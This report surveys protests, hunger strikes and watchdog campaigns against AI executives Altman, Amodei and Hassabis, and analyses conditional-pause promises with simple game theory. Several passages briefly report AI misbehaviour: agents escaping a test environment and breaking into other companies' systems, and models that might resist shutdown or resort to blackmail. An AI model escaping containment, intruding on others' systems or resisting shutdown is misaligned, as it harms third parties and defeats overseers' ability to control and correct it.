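# Protests, hunger strikes and campaigns aimed at named AI company executives

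## Who is protesting, whom they name and what they demand

Since 2023, activists have protested against the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence, mainly in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, and in London, where Google DeepMind is based. They have marched, chained doors shut, fasted on the pavement and published files on company leaders. Most of the organisers believe that a future AI system could escape human control and cause human extinction, and they want companies to stop or pause before anyone builds it. The people who join them often have other worries too, including lost jobs, rising rents and the energy that data centres use. Crowds are small compared with those for other causes, ranging from a few dozen to a few hundred people.

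The campaigns mainly address three chief executives. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and went public in November 2026. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Each has a large say in what his organisation trains and releases, but Altman and Amodei answer to boards and Hassabis to Alphabet's management.

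Several terms recur in the demands. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system about as able as a person across most intellectual work, and superintelligence means AI that would exceed human ability in virtually all of it. Many activists expect AGI to lead to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, described RSI at a rally outside Anthropic, which KTVU covered in November 2026 in *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*. He asked the crowd to picture a swarm of AIs that write code, run experiments, share the results, propose hypotheses and then train new AIs, and said the companies planned to automate the whole process.

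### PauseAI and its American counterpart

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Its first public action, according to PauseAI's *About Us*, was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. PauseAI took its name from a March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, called for a pause in training the most powerful systems. PauseAI wants a worldwide halt to frontier development until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. It stays out of party politics. It does not object to using existing AI, and it uses AI models to translate its website.

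PauseAI asks protesters to accept a code of conduct that commits them to nonviolence and to obeying all applicable laws. The code also bans offensive language and derogatory remarks. Much of what other marchers have since shouted about Altman and Amodei would break that rule.

PauseAI US is a separate organisation that both lobbies and demonstrates. Its leader, Holly Elmore, has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and used to work on wild animal welfare. Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that when a man attacked Altman's house in April 2026, Elmore was on her way to Washington for a demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress. Relations with the parent movement have since worsened, judging by a post on the forum LessWrong titled *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. Commenters there argued over Elmore's public judgments of other people's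 moral character, and over whether someone who advances AI without knowing the danger deserves the same condemnation as someone who knows it.

PauseAI has been a Dutch foundation since February 2024 and is funded by donations, merchandise and grants, according to its *Legal Information*. Goldman found that its largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, whose letter gave PauseAI its name. The institute also supports the American group, and its grant page, *PauseAI US* (2026), lists a recommended grant of $200,000. Earlier, in *AMA PauseAI US needs money*, Elmore (2024) appealed to the public for donations after a grant-maker that had given her group several smaller awards left it out of its main round.

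### Stop AI and the quarrel over breaking the law

Guido Reichstadter met Sam Kirchner through PauseAI. In 2022, Reichstadter had already fasted for two weeks over climate change and spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington over abortion rights. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) describes how the two men bonded over civil resistance and direct action, which PauseAI did not permit. They disagreed with PauseAI over civil disobedience, which means openly and non-violently breaking a law as a protest and accepting the legal consequences. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. PauseAI gives a similar explanation in Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, saying that its leaders would not allow illegal actions, so Kirchner and Reichstadter started Stop AI, which would. PauseAI US says it has not worked with Stop AI since that group was founded, though Kirchner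 had helped organise a PauseAI protest before the split.

Elmore is cautious because she worries that the public will confuse her group with people of extreme views, so the group vets volunteers and tightly controls its message. Researchers who study social movements call this influence the radical flank effect, in which a movement's more extreme members increase or reduce support for its moderate members. Stop AI's founders were betting that they would increase support, or that the danger left no time to worry about the effect.

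They founded the group in 2024. Stop AI (2025) lists a third co-founder, Derek Allen, in a press release. In its written proposal, the group asks governments to permanently ban smarter-than-human AI, disband companies that work solely on general-purpose models, and destroy every existing model as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Governments would first outlaw any neural network whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, about what Stop AI says GPT-4 needed. They would then lower the limit to 10<sup>12</sup>, one ten-trillionth of that. The lower limit seems to rest on a confusion, because Stop AI justifies it by comparison with the 80 teraflops of IBM's Watson computer, and teraflops measure a machine's speed, not the total calculation used to train a model.

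Stop AI plans to achieve its goal by bringing 3.5% of the population into peaceful protest, a threshold it takes from Erica Chenoweth's research on resistance to tyrannical governments. It adds that a small number of people could also succeed if they barricaded the doors of AI offices and data centres often enough. The group promises never to turn violent and to condemn anyone who does.

Stop AI addresses all these demands to governments, but its members have blocked the doors of companies. Wynd Kaufmyn, one of its organisers, was sentenced to jail in June 2026 for helping to chain OpenAI's entrance shut. At her trial she had relied on the necessity defence, the argument that the law should excuse an offence committed to prevent a greater and imminent harm. After the sentence she said that Stop AI was turning from executives to the legislators in City Hall, since "they're the ones that need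 to stop those companies", as Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reported. Five months later, however, members of the group sat down in front of Anthropic's doors.

Accounts conflict on whether Reichstadter still belongs to Stop AI. In April 2026 the group wrote on X that it had removed both him and Kirchner in 2025 (Kirchner had by then disappeared). About two months later Reichstadter spoke at a Stop AI press conference, and Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) called him "currently affiliated" with the group. In November 2026 he had the megaphone at the Anthropic sit-in, where he told KTVU that he was a co-founder. He did co-found the group, but that doesn't show he is still a member. He may hold no position in Stop AI and still appear at its actions, but the April statement is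 hard to reconcile with Gazetteer SF's description.

### Stop the AI Race

Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, leads Stop the AI Race. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025) reported that he fasted outside Google DeepMind in September 2025 until he fainted and two doctors advised him to stop. His group first drew attention in March 2026 with a march of nearly 200 people in San Francisco. Its public actions have been marches and rallies, with no blockades.

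Its website makes a single demand, quoted in Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026), that every chief executive of a major AI laboratory publicly promise a conditional pause, meaning that they will stop developing frontier models if the other major developers credibly do the same. The condition is meant to answer the objection that a company which stops alone only hands the lead to its rivals. An executive who makes the promise gives up nothing until the others join. The hard part is that somebody has to check whether the other developers have really stopped.

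The website also cites Hassabis, who answered "I think so" when a Bloomberg journalist asked him in January 2026 about a collective pause. An interview reply falls well short of the public commitment the group wants. The dates alone also don't show that Trazzi's fast prompted the reply. Settling that question requires process tracing, which tests whether one event caused another by looking for the evidence each rival explanation would leave.

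Over 2026 the group took its demands to higher levels of authority. In September marchers asked San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to declare a local AI state of emergency and called on employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to resign, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). In November they asked the presidents of the United States and China, who were about to meet, for a treaty banning superintelligence. A former software engineer at that rally explained the reasoning to the news agency AFP, whose report appears in enikos.gr's *Stop The AI Race*. If only Anthropic slows down, the engineer said, OpenAI gains the lead, and if only the United States slows down, China does. This extends the reasoning behind a conditional pause from companies to countries, and no chief executive can meet the resulting demand.

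### Watchdogs and newer arrivals

Other campaigners run watchdog projects, which collect and publish evidence on how companies and their leaders behave. In June 2025, two of these projects jointly published *The OpenAI Files*, a collection of material on OpenAI's governance and Altman's conduct. They were the Midas Project, a nonprofit founded by Tyler Johnston, and the Tech Oversight Project, an American group that campaigns for tighter control of large technology companies. Both ask for better governance and more openness, and their method does not require breaking the law.

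In Britain, Harry Atkinson, who used to work in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set up Pull the Plug in late 2025 to demand legally binding citizens' assemblies on AI. It marched through London with PauseAI in February 2026. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* put the peak crowd at 300, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. The marchers wanted the chief executives of the leading companies to publicly support a pause, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*, which also covered a further march in November. ControlAI, an offshoot of the AI start-up Conjecture, shares much of the protesters' fear but persuades members of parliament to sign statements instead of holding demonstrations.

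Some of the more drastic actions of 2026 came from people outside the founding groups. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that thirteen students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours in August. In November, 22-year-old Elliot Callender began a fast outside Anthropic. According to Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*, he wants the company to stop recursive self-improvement, spend all its money lobbying for a treaty between two powers, and warn its users directly about its product. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) counted 2 December as his tenth day.

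### Asked, blamed or confronted

To say that a campaign is "aimed at" an executive can mean any of three things, and they carry different risks.

A campaign may name an executive because it wants him to act. Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* reported that marchers stopped outside Anthropic in March 2026 and demanded that Amodei publicly commit to a pause. Protesters who make such a demand assume that the executive can grant it, and they leave him a way to agree.

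Protesters may name an executive because they blame him personally for a danger, rather than blaming a company, an industry or a set of incentives. At the march of 11 July 2026, Trazzi led the crowd in chanting expletives against Altman and Amodei. He also told the crowd that the companies "can't stop the race, unless other people stop", which is an argument about incentives and partly excuses the two men.

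Campaigners may also confront Altman in person. In November 2025 a member of Stop AI's legal defence team served him with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. It called him to appear at the trial over the blockade. After the April 2026 arson attack on Altman's home, PauseAI and Stop AI both denied that the suspect had ever been a member. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned intimidation and harassment as well as violence.

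A single protest can both make demands and assign blame. Reichstadter began his fast in September 2025 with a post that called on Anthropic's "management, directors and employees" to end their "reckless actions". Gazetteer SF later summarized the fast as a demand that Amodei meet Reichstadter, acknowledge the danger and call for an end to the technology's development. That summary places on Amodei alone the responsibility that the post had assigned to the company's whole workforce.

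### Main actions, May 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Action | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | PauseAI protests outside Microsoft's lobbying office, Brussels | PauseAI |
| November 2023 | PauseAI protests outside the AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | PauseAI |
| February 2024 | PauseAI gathers outside OpenAI, San Francisco | PauseAI |
| May 2024 | PauseAI protests in thirteen countries before the Seoul summit | PauseAI |
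| 22 February 2025 | Stop AI members chain OpenAI's front door shut | Gazetteer SF |
| June 2025 | PauseAI protests outside Google DeepMind, London | PauseAI |
| June 2025 | The Midas Project and Tech Oversight Project publish a dossier on OpenAI | *The OpenAI Files* |
| September 2025 | Reichstadter fasts outside Anthropic; Trazzi and Denys Sheremet fast outside Google DeepMind | The San Francisco Standard |
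| November 2025 | Stop AI's defence team serves Altman with a subpoena on stage | Goldman |
| February 2026 | PauseAI and Pull the Plug march in London | Transformer |
| March 2026 | Stop the AI Race marches to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI | Futurism |
| 11 July 2026 | Stop the AI Race marches to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Financial Express |
| 10 August 2026 | Students occupy OpenAI's Washington office | Wilkins |
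| 17 September 2026 | Stop the AI Race marches from OpenAI to Anthropic and City Hall | Africanews |
| 14 November 2026 | Stop the AI Race rallies outside OpenAI for a US–China treaty | enikos.gr |
| 19 November 2026 | Stop RSI rallies and Stop AI blocks the doors at Anthropic; police arrest four | KTVU |
| November 2026 | PauseAI UK marches in London | Yeni Şafak |
| Late November 2026 | Callender begins a fast outside Anthropic, still under way on 2 December | Pho |

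## The case for naming executives

The people who name Altman, Amodei and Hassabis want different things from them. Reichstadter wanted Amodei to justify himself, Trazzi wants every chief executive to make the same promise, and Kaufmyn wanted to use Altman as a witness to the danger. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the safety nonprofit Evitable, spoke beside Kaufmyn before her trial and said the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads", according to Gazetteer SF. His complaint is about companies, and campaigners rely on four further claims to justify naming a chief executive: that he has the authority to decide, has admitted the danger himself, can answer for his conduct in a way a company can't, and would give up little by making a conditional promise.

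### The authority to decide

On the first day of his fast in September 2025, Reichstadter gave a security guard in Anthropic's lobby a letter asking Amodei for a meeting. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London are calling for an end to AI*, he demanded that Anthropic stop endangering lives by developing AI, that it use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations, and that Amodei explain why he believes he has the right to risk human lives.

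Trazzi's statement outside Google DeepMind a few days later makes the reasoning clearer. Remmelt (2025) reposted it in full in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*. Trazzi called on the company's management, directors and employees to do everything in their power to stop the race, but he addressed his one concrete request to Hassabis alone. He asked Hassabis to state publicly that DeepMind would halt frontier development if all the other major companies agreed to. An engineer can't make that commitment for the company, even though they can refuse to work on a model.

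Amodei has nearly conceded the point about authority. In November 2025 he said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that decisions about AI were being made "by a few companies, by a few people". CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* noted that Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their systems for safety, which left the companies and their leaders largely to police themselves. Leaders have also shown they can stop work. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

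But a pause at one company doesn't stop the others. The same month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that no single laboratory could realistically slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei was among them. A board could also replace a chief executive who stopped. So Amodei may be able to meet Reichstadter's demand that Anthropic stop, but that wouldn't end the danger. Reichstadter's second demand, about negotiations, seems to recognise this.

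The claim about authority is also strongest for that second demand, because executives decide what their companies ask of governments. Alex Bores, a state legislator and critic of the industry, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported the accusation and OpenAI's reply that it was working on safeguards governments had yet to require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. If Bores is right, OpenAI's leaders have helped preserve the lack of rules that makes it so hard for any company to slow down, and they could stop doing so without waiting for a rival.

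### What the executives have said about the danger

Reichstadter complained that Anthropic was building a technology "that their CEO acknowledges puts my life at risk". On the ninth day of his fast, he told Futurism that the companies were "consciously endangering" him and his family. Most people judge someone who knowingly endangers others more harshly than someone who didn't see the danger, so campaigners collect what executives have said about the risks.

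Altman made his best-known remark on 12 January 2023, at a venture capital event in San Francisco. *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT* (Bove, 2023) quoted him as saying that the worst case was "lights-out for all of us". Kaufmyn cited this remark as one of her reasons for blocking OpenAI's gates. Altman had also said that the good case was so good that anyone describing it would sound crazy. Excerpts in *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety* show that he went on to say that the danger he could see clearly was an accidental misuse of AI, that an AI would not just wake up and decide to be evil, and that much more safety work was needed. The accident he had in mind differs from the loss of control that Stop AI fears most. He was still describing a gamble, though one with an enormous potential benefit, and Krueger's complaint is that "all of us" includes people who never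 agreed to it.

Another remark by Altman, as Shin (2023) recalled it, was that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. This is weaker evidence, because Shin judged that Altman was at least partly joking.

Amodei signed the May 2023 statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", as did Altman and Hassabis. In September 2025, the month of Reichstadter's fast, he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, this included destabilising society and severe misuse as well as threats to human existence, but protesters could easily misquote it as a 25% chance of extinction. In a June 2026 essay that Financial Express quoted, he wrote that AI's rapid progress was creating "a perfect storm for a surprise seizure of power". Three months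 later he warned that within six to twelve months an AI could be able to lead a swarm of agents that took over the entire internet.

Anthropic warned investors in its IPO filing, published in October 2026, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that models might resist shutdown or even resort to blackmail to keep running, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic said the gravest risks would arise if people misused, replicated or weaponised advanced AI, or let it operate with too much autonomy. Risk factors filled 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's.

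A prospectus is a poor guide to what Amodei personally believes. Companies must disclose risks to investors, and Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that they commonly list many. Lawyers also shape the wording. A month before the filing, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had already raised the question of how Anthropic's law firm would handle the end of civilisation as a risk factor. The filing shows that Anthropic thought the risk serious enough to disclose, but it gives no probability. Amodei's 25% estimate is a better guide for campaigners who want to know his own view.

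Sceptics doubt the spoken warnings too. Courts and historians tend to trust an admission because it hurts the speaker, but talk of enormous power may help sell an AI company. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* noted that Anthropic called for a way to pause days after it had confidentially filed for its share offering. Amodei told CBS News that his concerns were genuine. The doubt doesn't help him much against the protesters, since they could also fault an executive for exaggerating the danger to raise money.

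Amodei's better defence is that a person can believe in the danger and still think that building AI is the right response to it. According to Stop The AI Race's (2026) announcement of its March 2026 march, he has argued that he can't slow down while "geopolitical adversaries" are developing the same thing about as fast. He has also described Anthropic as an attempt to put guardrails on an experiment. If others would build the same systems with less care, a worried person might reduce the danger by taking part. The executives' statements don't show whether that is true, but they do show that the executives knew of the danger, and a person who knowingly puts others at risk owes them a reason.

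### Asking a person to explain himself

Reichstadter's third demand was that Amodei give that reason. Unlike his other two demands, this one didn't require Amodei to stop any work or consult a rival, and he could have met it in an afternoon. Campaigners think such a question has to go to a person, because a company has no conscience and can hand the matter to a press office. Reichstadter thought other people at Anthropic were worth asking too, besides the chief executive. During the fast he retold the story in which Abraham bargains with God to spare Sodom if ten righteous people live there, and said, "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic."

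Kaufmyn hoped to get her answers under oath. Her defence team served Altman with a subpoena seeking evidence about the risks of AI. The court quashed it in December 2025, but Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that it would be "more than appropriate" for Altman to take the stand if the judge allowed the necessity defence. Unlike an interviewer or a man with a chalkboard on the pavement, a court can require a witness to answer.

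On its page for a second march, Trazzi's group, Stop The AI Race (2026), said it planned to ask Hassabis, Amodei and Altman for a plain yes or no on the conditional pause. Trazzi has since argued that an executive who says he "expects" to pause has made no commitment.

The softer wording came from a company, which counts against the claim that companies can't answer. Anthropic's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, wrote that if there were systems for checking that other developers had really stopped, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier did so too. The novelist Robin Sloan, who joined the July march, quoted the passage at length in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) and found it "encumbered by a few extra clauses" but close in spirit to what the marchers wanted. The passage is also more precise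 than anything the organisers quote Amodei as saying. According to their March page, he told an audience at Davos that if coordination were possible he would meet Hassabis "right now" and agree to pause. According to their next page, he said only that he would "figure something out" if the two of them were alone in the race. The second version is much weaker, and campaigners who build a case on spoken remarks will keep running into such differences.

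Companies can answer campaigners, often more carefully than their leaders do. But only an executive can explain his own beliefs and how he reconciles them with what he does. That explanation may be worth having, particularly from someone who has put the chance of disaster at one in four. But it binds nobody, and a chief executive can change his mind or leave. Even an explanation that completely satisfied Reichstadter would not have stopped Anthropic from training models.

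### What a conditional promise would cost

Trazzi wants a promise from executives, not just an explanation. Sloan wrote that he wouldn't have joined a march against AI in general, but that this one had an objective somebody could conceivably meet. Before the March protest, SFist (2026) noted that the organisers hadn't made clear what they wanted a pause to accomplish. The Anthropic Institute has since offered a purpose, which is to let society and research on controlling AI catch up with the technology. The organisers' main argument for the promise is that an executive seems to lose nothing by making it.

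A simple game with two companies, A and B, shows how far that is true. The numbers are invented for illustration, and a higher number means a better result for the company.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A races | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Suppose first that neither company can make a promise the other would believe. If B pauses, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by pausing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by pausing. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, when both could have had 4 by pausing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a term Axios applied to the AI companies in July 2026.

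Now suppose A promises to pause if B does, and verification is perfect, meaning inspectors would catch any secret training at once. If B has made the same promise, both pause and A gets 4. If B has refused, A's condition isn't met, so A keeps racing and gets 2. If A refuses to promise, it gets 2 either way, because any conditional promise by B never takes effect. So A never does worse by promising, and does better if B promises too.

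A promise to pause only if the other companies do is a good answer to one common objection. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that a pause was "literally impossible", since Elon Musk, whose company xAI is one of the competitors, would never slow down. If Musk refuses, the other executives' promises never take effect, and they lose nothing by having made them. Giansiracusa may be right that there would be no pause, but he hasn't given Amodei or Altman a reason to refuse to make the promise.

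Promising to pause becomes risky when inspectors can miss cheating. Suppose B promises to pause but secretly keeps training with probability *q*. If A keeps its word, it gets 4 when B is honest and 0 when B cheats, for an average of 4(1 − *q*). Refusing would give A 2, so promising is better only when 4(1 − *q*) is greater than 2, which requires *q* to be below one half. A can expect 3 if *q* is 0.25, but only 1.6 if *q* is 0.6, in which case it should refuse.

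The threshold of one half depends on the numbers in the table. If A lost 4 points by falling behind a rival that cheated, instead of ending with 0, *q* would have to be below one quarter. Adding companies also lowers the threshold, and Trazzi's demand covers every major laboratory in the world. If A had four rivals that each cheated independently, and one cheating rival was enough to leave A with nothing, *q* would have to be below about 16% for each of them.

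The promise also leaves each company with a reason to cheat. While B is pausing, A can get 5 by secretly racing and only 4 by keeping its word, and the same is true for B. Better inspection can remove that reason. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d*, and both companies then go back to racing, which gives A 2. Cheating brings A 5(1 − *d*) + 2*d* on average, or 5 − 3*d*, which is more than 4 only if *d* is below one third. With these numbers, cheating would bring less than keeping the promise even if inspectors missed half of all secret training.

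The executives' own warnings are also a reason to question the scores in the table. Giving racing alone a 5 treats winning as a prize, but someone who believed that the winner's system might kill everyone, including the winner, should score it lower. If it were worth 3, each company would prefer to pause as long as the other did. Each would still need stronger evidence than a speech that the other saw things the same way.

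A company that gives up little by making a promise can also withdraw it easily. Anthropic used to say it would halt the development of more powerful models if adequate safeguards weren't ready, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026. According to PC Gamer, the company reasoned that the pledge was pointless while everyone else was blazing ahead. The old pledge didn't depend on what rivals did, so in the game it meant pausing alone, for a score of 0, and it's no surprise that a company under pressure gave it up. A conditional promise wouldn't put Anthropic under the same pressure. But rivals who watched the company abandon one pledge have some reason to doubt the next. This is probably the best argument for Trazzi's insistence on a public commitment, which an executive would at least be embarrassed to break.

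Embarrassing an executive can't replace inspection, and an executive can provide only part of that. Stop The AI Race wants independent auditors to make sure that everyone complies. Amodei could let auditors into Anthropic tomorrow, but he can't let them into OpenAI, let alone a laboratory in China. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development. It didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* made clear. Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the statement. Campaigners can fairly ask an executive to make the promise, admit the auditors and lobby for the treaty. But the value of his promise depends on checks on his rivals, which require either their consent or a government that can compel them.

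## The case for pressing companies and governments instead

If an executive's promise is worth only as much as the checks on his rivals, campaigners could work on those checks instead of pressing the executive. PauseAI reached that conclusion early. In its *Theory of Change*, the group argues that people inside the AI laboratories tend to understand the risks but have strong incentives to put capabilities ahead of safety, so nobody should expect "a local pause". In another version of the page, it wrote that it didn't expect any single company or country to pause, so on this view Amodei's sincerity hardly matters.

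Other critics of personal campaigns would object even if executives had the power to stop. Some think elected governments should make the decision, and some expect personal attacks to drive away people whose help the campaigners need.

### What a concession is worth

Suppose a campaign succeeds and an executive agrees to slow down. His board or investors may remove him before the slowdown has much effect, and rivals may build what his company held back. A rough estimate of the benefit is:

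*effect = slowdown × chance that he keeps his post × share of the slowdown that rivals don't make up*

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an executive agrees to delay his company's next frontier model by 12 months. If he has a 60% chance of keeping his post and rivals make up three quarters of the delay, the expected effect is 12 × 0.6 × 0.25, or 1.8 months, rather than the year campaigners thought they had won.

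If a government imposes the same delay on every company in its territory, the second factor becomes 1, because the law binds whoever holds the post. If foreign companies offset a tenth of the delay, the effect is 12 × 1 × 0.9, or 10.8 months, six times as much.

But the formula leaves out the campaign's chance of success. If the executive has a 40% chance of agreeing and the law a 5% chance of passing, the expected benefit is 0.72 months from the executive and 0.54 from the law. With these numbers, the law is the better target only if its chance of passing is more than a sixth of the executive's chance of agreeing. A government's decision also may not last. The Trump administration rescinded President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*

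The factors also affect one another. An executive would probably keep his job after a two-week delay but might lose it after a two-year one, which would also give rivals far longer to catch up. Rivals might also follow his example, and the world would then gain more than his own company's delay. Trazzi's conditional promise is meant to remove the last factor, because no rival can make up the difference if every company has to pause.

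The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* (2022) that a campaign to shame AI companies would do the most damage to those "most capable of feeling shame", which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If their leaders slowed down or their employees quit, the lead would pass to companies such as Facebook that cared less about safety. He asked whether his readers would prefer OpenAI to get superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to get it in 2044, then added China in 2048. On this argument, a campaign could delay superintelligence by four years and still leave the world worse off. Alexander said he had made up the dates and conceded that a much longer delay might give researchers time to learn how to control a superintelligence.

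Alexander's argument depends on the leading companies being more careful than the ones behind them. Felix de Simone, an organising director at PauseAI US, rejects that premise. He complained to Transformer that some people in AI safety still sort the companies into "good guys" and "bad guys", when all of them have joined "the same race to the bottom". If de Simone is right, campaigners have no reason to spare the three companies Alexander wanted to protect, and no special reason to single out those companies' leaders.

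Pressure on a whole company may work no better than pressure on its leader. *Go Mobilize*, an essay on what AI campaigners can learn from the protests against genetically modified crops, argues that campaigns aimed at AI firms are unlikely to stop development because AI developers respond less to short-term profit than biotechnology firms did. But the essay also mentions several cases in which public pressure changed a large technology company's decisions.

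PauseAI has therefore looked further up the supply chain for companies that have no close rivals. Nvidia designs virtually all the chips that developers use for training, TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC relies on lithography machines from ASML. PauseAI claims that if any one of the three paused, the entire AI industry would too. That is an overstatement, because data centres could keep training on the chips they already own, but other suppliers could replace very little of the lost production. Leaders who agreed to pause would still risk losing their jobs, since shareholders would hardly keep a chief executive who stopped selling Nvidia's main product. PauseAI proposes lobbying both these companies and the governments that have leverage over them, and the governments look like the better target.

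A court can also bind a company no matter who runs it. Rachael Kent, a lecturer at King's College London, won a British class action against Apple over its App Store pricing. She told the London marchers in February 2026 that her case showed that even technology monopolies "are not above the law", Transformer reported. On its fundraising page, PauseAI US says it will "pursue legal strategies to slow AI". But Kent could rely on competition law, and campaigners who want a judge to halt a training run will have a much harder time finding a law that forbids it.

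### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 tested how secure an AI company's leader is. The board dismissed Altman, saying he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest partner, briefly hired him. In an open letter, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him there unless the board resigned. Within days he was back in charge, and most of the directors who had dismissed him had left.

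Helen Toner, one of those directors, gave her side in May 2024. *Sam Altman's reputation gets dragged further into the mud* (Meyer, 2024) lists her main allegations: that the board had received no warning before OpenAI announced ChatGPT, that Altman had not told it he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had misinformed it multiple times about the company's safety processes. OpenAI replied that an independent review had found that the board did not act out of concern about product safety, security or the pace of development.

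According to the review, speed played no part in the board's decision to remove Altman. Toner said the board removed him because he had withheld information from it. Neither explanation is that he slowed down, so the crisis can't be used to estimate how likely a leader is to lose his post after making a concession to protesters.

Altman's return does show that a chief executive can have more power than his company's rules give him, since the board had the authority to dismiss him but couldn't make the dismissal last. Campaigners who name him can take some encouragement from this, because a board that wanted to get rid of a cautious Altman might find it just as hard. But he owed his return to other people, and they might not have rescued a leader who had stopped training models. Microsoft and many of the employees held a stake in the business, and even Meyer, who thought the allegations made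 Altman look untrustworthy, wrote that there was "no question that the man knows how to drive business".

Microsoft's offer is better evidence for the argument about rivals. If Altman had stayed at Microsoft and his employees had joined him, OpenAI's board would have removed its chief executive, but most of the company's work would have continued elsewhere. Few campaigns that blame an executive can hope for more than his removal, and in this case that might not have slowed the work at all.

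Meyer's colleague Jeremy Kahn used the same facts to argue for a lasting institution. He saw Altman's lack of integrity and the board's failure to supervise him as reasons to create "a regulator with enough expertise and authority" to oversee the companies.

### Who ought to decide

Elmore would object to leaving the matter to executives even if they could end the race by themselves. She told the podcaster Liron Shapira, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, that the way to deal with the danger was "through elected governments, through democracy, through diplomacy". She thinks some insiders hope their own company will win and usher in a new world, which she likened to "a coup of everyone on Earth". In her view, safety staff at Anthropic talk about reaching the next era safely but ignore who will control it.

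Elmore's argument implies that protesters who plead with a chief executive such as Amodei to pause partly accept that the decision is his. Even if he agreed, he could later change his mind, and the public would have no more say than before. Reichstadter came close to this point when he asked, in Anthropic's lobby, what right Amodei had to risk other people's lives, but Elmore takes her case to Congress.

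Elmore had expected PauseAI US to spend much of its time protesting directly against the industry, and it did hold demonstrations outside AI companies in San Francisco. She has since moved to Washington, and the group now concentrates on getting constituents to talk to their representatives. She described the Capitol Hill event of April 2026 to Goldman as "democratic change through democratic means". *PauseCon US*, the group's invitation to its 2026 conference, promised workshops on lobbying, meetings between participants and all their congressional offices, and a demonstration outside the Capitol. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* lists what the group wanted from Congress: a treaty between the United States and China to halt frontier AI, public statements about the risk of extinction, and support for the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers submit advanced models for federal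 evaluation.

*Explaining the Joke*, an essay in favour of a pause, describes politicians as "surprisingly receptive" but says they need assurance that their constituents will support them if they take the lead. PauseAI says it is organising such supporters and has a presence in more than 15 countries. Its British branch secured an open letter signed by 63 politicians, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. A hunger strike outside a company is a poor way to assure politicians of voters' support, because a senator can learn very little from one person's sacrifice about how many voters agree.

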